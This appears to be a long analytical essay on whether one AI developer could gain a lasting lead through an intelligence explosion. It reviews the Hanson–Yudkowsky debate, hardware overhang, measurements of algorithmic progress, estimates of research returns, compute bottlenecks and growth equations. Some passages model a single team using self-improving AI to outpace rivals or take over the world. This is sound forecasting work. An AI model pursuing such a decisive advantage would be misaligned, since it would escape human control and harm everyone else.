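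The economist James Miller, another guest contributor, pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed, so the leader's higher revenue would give it no financial advantage. That seems right, but his example supposes that the rival needs a long time to develop a cost-effective design, and borrowing does not necessarily shorten that time.

Yudkowsky mentioned a middle course in the same exchange. The leader can keep its source code private and sell services, as many companies do. A rival that rents an AI researcher this way gets its speed, and as many copies as the rival can pay for, but cannot see its code or redesign it. The leader can also rent out last year's version while using this year's itself. Rivals would then get part of the advantage after a delay.

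### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees shared a planet with the same iron ore, wild grasses and lightning fires. Hanson's argument correctly implies that none of these explains why only one lineage built cities. But a resource available to both could still give an advantage to only one, as iron ore did to the species that learned to smelt it.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributed the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, which in humans came from language, free hands and wide ranges. He used this to argue that human dominance can be explained without a great improvement in brain architecture.

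It may well show that, but it also supports Yudkowsky's position. On Hanson's account, two species had the beginnings of the same ability, and it became enormously valuable to the one that first developed it past a certain point. So the first to cross a threshold can gain a very large advantage, even without a grand insight.

Yudkowsky thought the brain itself had made the difference, and asked why nobody could raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. He mentioned Kanzi, an ape who as an infant picked up skills by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who never did science. Hanson answered that very few animals accept domestication, and that chimpanzees willing to follow orders could do many jobs, even in a laboratory. Hanson's answer explains why chimpanzees don't work as laboratory assistants, but not why they make no discoveries of their own.

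The comparison is much less useful for estimating how long a lead would last. Humans never lost their lead because chimpanzees could do so little to copy them or trade with them. By Yudkowsky's figure, the two lineages had also been separate for about five million years. AI teams can copy one another and trade, and they may be only weeks apart.

Even the human advantage took effect slowly at first. Hanson noted that whatever first appeared in humans made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger.

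### Two teams a week apart

Suppose two teams have the same design, the same number of chips and the same insights, but one has an AI that can do research a week before the other has an equally good one. If the field is crowded, a gap this short is more likely than one of several years because, as Hanson wrote in 2008, the best competitor's lead over the second best is smaller when there are more competitors.

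The value of the extra week depends on how fast the AI improves. If its ability doubles every year and the second team follows the same path a week later, the first team is always 1.3% ahead. The lead is 17% if ability doubles every month, and a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. These figures assume that the leader doesn't use its lead to improve faster, which would widen the gap.

A lead of 17% would probably not drive the second team out of business. In the live debate, Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis by Shulman in which whoever had emulations that ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He then cited a study against it that found factories differ in productivity by a factor of five and the less efficient ones take ten years to close. He conceded the point "in real life", but only because markets are inefficient.

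How much the first team can exploit its lead also depends on how its AI improves. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. If the next big improvement requires such a run, a team that starts a week earlier finishes only a week earlier, which leaves it little time to exploit its lead. Changes to a scaffold are much quicker. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, made about forty new versions of its scaffold a week.

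So the same week could make almost no difference or could decide the race. If it decided the race, the cause would be an ordinary delay, such as one from a late delivery of chips. This is consistent with Hanson's three steps, because the other team lacks that week. But it is very different from the powerful insight he thought a winning team would need.

### Emulation when computing is cheap

Whole-brain emulation, the exception Hanson allowed, raises the same difficulty for his note. Emulating a brain takes a scanner, a model of how brain cells behave, and a computer powerful enough to run the result. Hanson accepted that success would come suddenly, because an emulation is useless until it is right, even if it is close, and then it works as well as a person. He compared it to a signal from aliens, which is noise until somebody decodes it and learns many technical secrets.

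What happens next depends on which of the three technologies is ready last. If it is the computer, the first emulation will be expensive to run, so the team cannot afford many copies. If it is the scanner, Hanson expected a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan once the price had fallen far enough. He thought finishing the model last would be more disruptive, because no one could predict when researchers would complete it. Computers would already be cheap when the first team did.

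*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) analysed the same mechanism for AI in general. It started from a common argument that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap, and that AI with human abilities would follow within about two decades. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, summarised the paper's answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He observed that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This suggested that a shortage of ideas was holding AI back. Ideas depend on steps that researchers must take in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten.

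If hardware is the limit, the first AI with human abilities will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left over for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough, and by the time someone finds the missing idea, there is far more computing power than one mind needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and noted that it could occur with emulations too. He concluded that AI that came early would take off fairly gently, while AI that came late would take off sharply and give strong advantages to whoever was first.

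Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and a project could afford to run one emulation on the day computers become powerful enough. If the model of the brain is ready ten years after that day, the project can run 32 copies for the same money. If the model is ready after twenty years, the project can run about a thousand.

Every team can buy those chips at the same price, so by the reasoning in Hanson's note they should give no one an advantage. Yet in his exception, they are why the first team gets so far ahead. That team does need a working model, which the others lack, but the model could be a small final correction to work done all over the world. Yudkowsky described it as "one little extra year" that one laboratory had added, and Hanson did not object.

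Cheap computing would also help the second team, which could run a thousand copies of its own emulation as soon as it worked. A hardware overhang makes each month of the first team's lead more valuable, but it doesn't make the lead longer. The exception would be if the first team used its lead to buy up the hardware, as Shulman suggested in 2008.

Hanson thought an overhang relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run millions of AI researchers, which would be such a surplus of computing, though for AI that is not an emulation. If they are right, the exception matters more than Hanson thought.

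Hanson's argument is therefore valid for advantages that a team can use without capable AI, such as exact storage. For copying, thinking speed and self-editing, it also needs the premise that rival teams will have AI able to use them at about the same time and cost. Hanson may well have believed this, since he expected progress to come in small steps and to leak between teams. But the premise does not follow from every team having silicon and editable code.

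## Whether a few large insights could separate one team from the rest

Hanson thought a winning team would need private insights. These would have to be large enough to outweigh everything the other teams discover between them, and the team would have to find them faster than its rivals could catch up. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2011 that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights are. He later called this property lumpiness. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for the research group AI Impacts, explained it as how far AI will advance through a few big improvements instead of a steady series of small ones.

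### Twenty doublings

Hanson had put rough numbers on the idea in *Wrapping Up*, a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection. Suppose a project finds twenty deep insights in a row, and each doubles its system's effectiveness, which is just enough to let it find the next. Together they multiply it by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. Hanson thought this would be "nowhere near enough" for the project to take over the world, so Yudkowsky's scenario needed many more insights, or much more powerful ones.

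Hanson didn't explain why a factor of a million falls so far short, but the shortfall depends on the project's starting size. If it begins with a ten-millionth of the world's productive capacity, twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million, bring it to about a tenth of what everyone else has. A project that begins with a thousandth needs only ten doublings to match the rest of the world. He was thinking of a small team, and a very large company would need fewer doublings.

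The pace of discovery matters too. Suppose rivals learn each insight six months after the first team finds it. A team that finds one every month will stay about six insights ahead, which is a factor of 64. A team that finds one every two years will be ahead by a factor of two for six months, then level with its rivals for the next eighteen. Hanson therefore asked what evidence there was for a "dense sequence" of powerful insights. In the AI research he had looked at, people were rearranging a few old ideas about architecture in systems that badly lacked content.

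Yudkowsky answered a similar challenge by distinguishing whether compact insights exist from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. He had compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised long lists of things to do with acid because they didn't know about atoms. Chemistry became much easier once scientists had the right idea. Hanson answered that some systems are a mass of details, and that nobody can master them without mastering the details. Both kinds of subject exist, but in 2008 neither man could show which kind intelligence was.

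### The arguments of 2011

Hanson's summary of the live debate lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful insights. The most important was probably the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to culture. Another was that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common factor that a designer might increase. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes, such as clever people marrying each other, or some feature of brain chemistry that helps with every task. Neither would mean that clever people have a different brain architecture.

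That is a good answer to an argument about architecture, but it is less reassuring about how large a lead could be. If a single resource improved every mental skill, a team that could get more of it would benefit greatly, and in AI the obvious candidate for that resource is compute.

Yudkowsky also mentioned the many specific ways human reasoning fails. Hanson answered that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources. He argued that as computing became cheaper, artificial minds could become more reliable without new ideas about architecture.

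The best-supported of Hanson's own five reasons was that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful innovations are rarer and usually depend on many smaller ones. He expected intelligence to follow this pattern because it covers nearly every mental task.

The pattern has exceptions. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where a big innovation may have supplied much of the value. A reader of the post pointed out that many of the improvements leading to the first atomic bomb added nothing to its explosive yield individually, but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons. In such a case, whoever takes the last small step gets the bomb.

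Hanson also argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. He cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Hanson said Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and he then built Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast. His point about hardware has held up much better than his point about Cyc.

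### AlphaGo Zero

The two men also argued about computer Go. After a program from the AI company DeepMind beat a leading professional in 2016, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a single product a great deal. But he argued that a human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a whole nation's, and that nations grow steadily because they draw on the work of many teams. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI made larger and more general gains than other software.

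DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, appeared in October 2017. It learned only by playing against itself and surpassed human players after three days. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and had a simpler design than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. He also noted that one laboratory was well ahead of everyone else, and that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any self-improvement.

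The laboratory's lead is the part of the example most relevant to a race between teams. Yudkowsky wrote that if no one else could build the program, either Google had chips that others couldn't get, or DeepMind was unusually skilled at using existing ideas, or both. Neither advantage is a secret insight, so his example shows that one laboratory can lead in a narrow field, but not that the kind of discovery Hanson had in mind produced the lead.

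Hanson replied that one large advance in AI was weak evidence about the usual size of advances, just as one very large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In March 2018 he proposed a test. If progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. The spread of citations is very similar from one field to another, and he expected the same of recent machine learning.

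A few days later he pointed out a possible flaw in this argument. Researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field, so the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was a small advance or a revolutionary one. Hanson thought this unlikely, but unless someone rules it out, similar citation patterns don't show that progress is equally lumpy in every field.

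The second large advance was arguably GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to these models. A simple, standard architecture with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised programs. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the models had a wide range of abilities, so Hanson could not dismiss them as narrow.

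But they also fit his view in important respects. They learned from an enormous amount of human-written text, which is content in his sense, and they needed far more hardware than earlier language models. OpenAI didn't own the architecture either, since researchers at Google had published it in 2017.

Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 Overcoming Bias post about a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. Hanson noted that Drexler's claim was about how lumpy tasks are, whereas his own was about how lumpy innovation is. He compared the fear of one all-purpose AI to Marx's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies, a view most scholars now reject. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, one of Drexler's critics, thought a single system trained for the whole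 job would usually outperform one assembled from parts.

Shah has been closer to the truth about tasks so far, because one language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. But several companies have such a model, so an AI can take over many tasks without its team taking over the industry.

### How the predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made predictions in passing that people can now check. Hanson thought Cyc was promising, while Yudkowsky thought it was nearly worthless and was clearly right. Hanson thought brain emulation was somewhat more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Yudkowsky expected AI first, and it is now far ahead. Hanson also told Bergal in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, which already looks much too long.

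Hanson did better on two points that matter more to a race. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ so much in design that one could not easily use another's improvements. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, and nearly all the leading language models now use versions of one architecture. Yudkowsky also estimated in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Every major advance since then has used far more hardware than that.

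Both verdicts can be disputed. Two separately trained language models can't simply combine what they have learned, and averaging their weights generally works only if they started from the same partly trained model, so Yudkowsky was partly right about learned knowledge. But a better training method transfers easily, and that is the kind of insight Hanson was discussing.

AI teams have needed a lot of hardware in practice, even if, as Yudkowsky's defenders can argue, that is because researchers don't know a better way. A laboratory in 2008 with today's papers might have got a long way on the machines it had. If the defenders are right, a much more efficient design has yet to be found.

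In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or possibly only one or two big ones, separated the AI of the day from human ability. Hanson expected thousands of small ones. This prediction is the most relevant here but also the hardest to score, because the basic design is simple, which seems to favor Yudkowsky, yet each new model takes a lot of work, which seems to favor Hanson. Measurements of where the progress came from are a better guide.

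### Where algorithmic progress came from

The usual measure of a new method is how much less compute it needs to reach the same performance as an old one. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, the gain is fivefold. One well-known estimate is that such gains multiplied to about 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured gain from combining the components was only 7.9-fold.

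They then tested whether some innovations help more as models grow. They compared the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, with the LSTM, which many language models used before it. They trained both at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder level, which took more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

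A second innovation with the same property concerned how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Researchers at OpenAI advised in 2020 that most of any increase should go into model size, but DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that size and text should grow together. By 2023 the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7.

All the innovations together produced a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, these two made up 88% of it, and the transformer alone made up 72%. On this evidence, progress came mainly from very few insights, as Yudkowsky expected, but much of the benefit arrived only as developers bought more compute, which Hanson might have expected.

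Converted to the doublings in Hanson's calculation, the transformer's factor of 352 is between eight and nine, and the correction to training budgets adds almost two more. The full 3,360 is just under twelve. Even the older estimate of 22,000, which covers eleven years of work by the entire field, is only between fourteen and fifteen. The comparison is rough, because needing less compute is not quite the same as being more effective. Still, to find twenty such doublings in private, a team would have to outdo what the whole field achieved in those eleven years.

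Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress can appear to continue when nobody has a new idea. If developers keep using one modern design and train larger models each year, the design's efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to grow by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Yet the same design stays exactly twice as efficient as a transformer that lacks its latest feature. Steady growth in measured algorithmic progress is therefore not good evidence that new insights are arriving frequently.

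These results depend on extrapolating from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000 estimate, notes this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), though he found the result persuasive overall. The total is also sensitive to details. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of 6,930 from Gundlach's group, about twice the later one.

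In both versions, gains that don't depend on scale come to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. Other measurements suggest that this is too low. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the difference may come from software that makes better use of the same chips, which saves time without reducing the number of calculations.

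Ho thought better training data was at least as important as scale. His own guess of tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out almost six years later, but the two models don't look different enough for algorithms to explain a gain that large. Models had also kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by innovations that depend on scale.

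Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on every combination of seven published recipes for building a language model and seven public collections of text, dating from 2019 to 2025. On fairly easy tests, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest gave only a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a team could benefit from better data without the latest recipe.

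Better data seems much more like Hanson's many small contributions than like a theory of intelligence. Developers collected more of the web and learned to filter it better. But these models were small too, and Patel and Han point out that small models probably benefit more from careful filtering. They also think work on recipes was mainly valuable for stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which their experiment could hardly detect.

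### Private methods and public ones

None of these experiments shows how much a company gains from methods it keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson estimated this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with the compute used to train it, then separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and the company that made the model.

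No company seems to have taken the lead mainly through a secret insight. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Private methods did make a large difference to small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

The method could miss a recent insight, though. It gives each company a single fixed advantage for the whole period, so it would treat the gain from a discovery used in only one model as particular to that model. Even after allowing for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Private insight may explain some of this gap, though some is surely due to specialisation or luck.

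The two largest insights that Gundlach and colleagues identified didn't give anyone a lasting monopoly, because their discoverers published them. By the same extrapolation, if Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, it would have had a method about 77 times as efficient as its rivals' at the compute typical of that year's notable models. That is more than six of Hanson's doublings in one step. A single insight can therefore be large enough to separate one team from the rest, but only until the others learn of it.

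Publication doesn't make the benefit equal, either. Suppose a new method's gain in efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and one team has a hundred times as much compute as another. Even if both read about the method on the same day, the larger team gets four times the smaller team's gain. Its advantage in effective computing power grows from a hundredfold to four hundredfold.

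Something like this may already have happened. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over a decade for developers working at very small scales, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware. By their estimate, algorithms improved thousands of times for developers whose compute grew with that of notable models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly describes such innovations as a multiplier that grows with a model's compute. Such a method, even when published, can therefore widen the lead of a team that already has more chips.

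A large insight can also be hard for a small team to recognise. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest experiments, and another method might perform worse than existing ones until someone ran it at great expense. A small team could therefore discard the best idea in the field after a disappointing test.

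## When a lead compounds

A team could also extend its lead without any insight that its rivals lack, if being ahead speeds up its research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Whether he is right depends mostly on how the pace of progress changes as AI improves, and on how quickly rivals learn from the leader.

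### Months and ratios

Suppose two identical teams follow the same path, but one starts three months late and neither learns anything from the other. The late team can always do what the leader could do three months earlier, so the ratio of their abilities is the factor by which the leader has improved over the past three months.

The kind of growth determines what happens to the ratio. In the table, *t* is the time since the leader started, *s* is the follower's delay, and *p* and *g* are positive constants. *T* is the date when the accelerating curve would become infinite.

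| Growth | Ability at time *t* | Leader's ability divided by follower's | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | t^p | (t/(t − s))^p | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Exponential | e^(gt) | e^(gs) | Stays the same |
| Accelerating | 1/(T − t)^p | (1 + s/(T − t))^p | Grows without limit as *t* nears *T* |

If ability grows with the square of time, a team with a three-month lead is 78% ahead one year after it started, but only 5% ahead after ten years. If ability doubles every year, the same team is always 19% ahead.

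Accelerating growth can widen the ratio between two teams' capabilities even if it would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If both teams kept to this pattern, a team that started three months before its rival would be about 1.7 times as capable when the rival started, and 9.2 times as capable nine months later.

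The ratio between two teams' abilities also depends on the scale used to measure them, while a lead in months does not. Ord points out that the Elo ratings of chess players are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A chess program rated 3,300 has a rating 1.1 times that of a program rated 3,000, but it is 5.6 times as strong on the odds scale. Progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo, so it has been exponential in strength. If one program trailed another by a fixed delay, the ratio between them would therefore shrink on the Elo scale and stay constant on the odds scale.

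There is no agreed scale for general intelligence. Economists who model AI research often measure efficiency instead, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing. Efficiency has a natural unit, because an AI that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. But this measure leaves out the possibility that a smarter AI could do things that no number of copies of a weaker one could.

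### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. Applied to AI, it can be written as

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of the AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in the software takes more effort than the last.

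All three kinds of growth follow from this equation. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. In the long run *A* grows as a power of time, t^(1/β), so the ratio between two identical teams' efficiencies shrinks towards one. If the number of researchers rises by a steady percentage each year, the extra effort can make up for the increasing difficulty. Efficiency then grows exponentially, at λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce, and the ratio stays constant.

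Acceleration becomes possible when AI does the research. If a team has a fixed amount of computing *C*, its supply of research labour is *C* × *A*, because more efficient software means more copies. Putting this in place of *L* gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with *A*. Progress then speeds up without any more chips or people, and the leader's ratio over an identical team that started later grows faster and faster. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as *A* rises.

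The returns parameter *r*, which determines whether automated research accelerates, is λ/β in this notation. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made it central to the debate. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers, which is more than the next doubling of effort requires. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort adds only 41% to the number of researchers, and progress slows. Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise takes different values.

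Suppose AI does all the research, researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), and the leader's first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. A team that starts three months after the leader is behind by a factor of 1.16 when it starts. The factor grows to 1.4 two years after the leader started, 2.6 after three years, and 17 after three years and four months. If *r* is 1, the factor stays at 1.19. If *r* is 0.5, it falls from 1.25 to 1.07 by the end of the leader's third year.

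When *r* is 2, the equation gives the leader infinite efficiency about a month after the last of those dates, so something the equation leaves out must stop the process first. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. The models can still be useful if they fit well for part of the growth.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Karthik Tadepalli calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

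Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based an estimate on progress in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced separate figures for vision and for language models. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
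|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. If researchers never duplicate work, each doubling at the chess value takes about 15% longer than the last, and the ratio between the leader and a late team slowly shrinks, but at the language-model value each doubling takes about 28% less time, and the late team soon falls far behind. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times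 as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates depend on measurements of efficiency, which differ widely. If Tadepalli had used only the gains that do not depend on scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments put at 9% a year, *r* would have been about 0.1. Using the fall in the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for better hardware, would have given about 1.4. Epoch AI argues that older analyses used figures for software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But those analyses also ignored the innovations that work only with more compute, and accounting for these makes an explosion look less likely. Davidson and Houlden warn that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence their results, and Ho and Whitfill attribute much of the disagreement between experts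 to a lack of strong evidence.

All these values of *r* apply once AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli also considered the period before that, when some tasks still need people. In that model, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does and also take over the remaining ones fast enough. Human researchers limit the pace of research if AI only becomes more efficient, while a fixed stock of chips leaves less computing for each task if AI only takes over more of them.

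Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, producing an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this share of plausible input combinations as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, mainly because AI has been taking over longer tasks quickly. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

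Cunningham and colleagues also put the return to research at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, must add at least 15% to research. They estimate that each point has added about 9% so far, based on a reported speed-up that they consider too high. On these figures the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

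### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A team needs computing power to run experiments as well as copies of its AI. If it has a thousand times as many AI researchers but can run no more experiments than before, most of them may have little to do but wait for results. How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can reduce the need for experiments, for example by choosing them better or learning more from small ones.

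Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between two inputs. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing, and the condition for acceleration is still that *r* is above 1. If it is below 1, computing sets a ceiling on research output, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this unlikely, since even a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* must be above 1 divided by labour's share of the research effort, which is 2 if labour and computing have equal shares.

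To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper compared with wages over that time. The more a company responds to such a change by buying computing instead of hiring, the better computing substitutes for staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

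But models also became much larger, and testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing a company's total research computing with the number of experiments it could run near the scale of its largest models. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace large experiments.

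The same data thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu admit that if it changed a lot, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

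The transformer's advantage became very large only with more computing, which favours the less optimistic result. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make useful predictions from very small models and may learn to make better ones. Tom Davidson, who had argued jointly with Eth that an explosion was plausible, took up the problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He called his answer a best guess that he could easily imagine changing.

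If computing is the bottleneck, a head start would fade but an advantage in chips would last. When experiments limit two teams with equal computing, their research effort stops growing and a three-month delay matters less and less. But by the growth equation, a team that always has twice the research effort of another ends up with 2^r times the other's efficiency, or about 2.3 times if *r* is 1.2. The team with more chips would stay ahead even if the other team had built an AI researcher first.

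Its lead could also grow through sales. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more computing, and the computing produces better AI. This loop can run inside a single company, which can usually buy more chips without raising their price much. It is slower than improving software because chips and data centres take time to build, but it could widen a lead even when AI researchers alone could not.

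### How short a cycle can get

AI improves itself in steps. A team has to design, make and test a change, then put the new system to work, before the next step can benefit. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that ability cannot become infinite by any particular date unless the generation time falls quickly towards zero. For example, if each step takes at least a day, only a limited number can fit in before that date, however large the steps are.

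Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a lower limit. An AI can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but he expects such changes to eventually stop helping if the model inside stays the same. Better training takes months, and new chip-making equipment can take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

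On that path, a lead would compound only part of the time. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the ratio between two teams three months apart would rise from 1.19 to 8. It would stay there while growth was steady, then fall back towards one as the leader reached its limit and the follower caught up. The follower might not catch up completely, though. Ord points out that an explosion could stall because of limitations in the AI that started it, and two teams might start with different AIs. While ahead, the leader might also have taken something its rival could not get back.

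When a generation of AI takes much longer to develop than the gap between two teams, the leading team has the better AI only some of the time. For example, if each generation takes three months and one team is a week ahead, that team has the better AI for one week in every thirteen. Both teams have the same generation for the other twelve.

### When the follower learns from the leader

In practice, the follower learns from the leader's publications, products and former employees as well as from its own research. The discussion so far has left out this learning from the leader. A simple model shows how much difference such spillover can make. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and it is not a forecast.

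Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's ability divided by the follower's, so that *x* is 0 when they are equal and 1 when the leader is about 2.7 times as capable. The leader's own research makes its ability grow at the rate g₁, and the follower's own research adds growth at the rate g₂. Spillover closes a fraction *d* of the logarithmic gap per year. The gap then changes according to

dx/dt = g₁ − g₂ − d × x

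Without spillover, *d* is zero and the gap grows for as long as the leader's own research is faster. With spillover, a wider gap gives the follower more to learn, and the gap settles where the two effects cancel, at

x = (g₁ − g₂)/d

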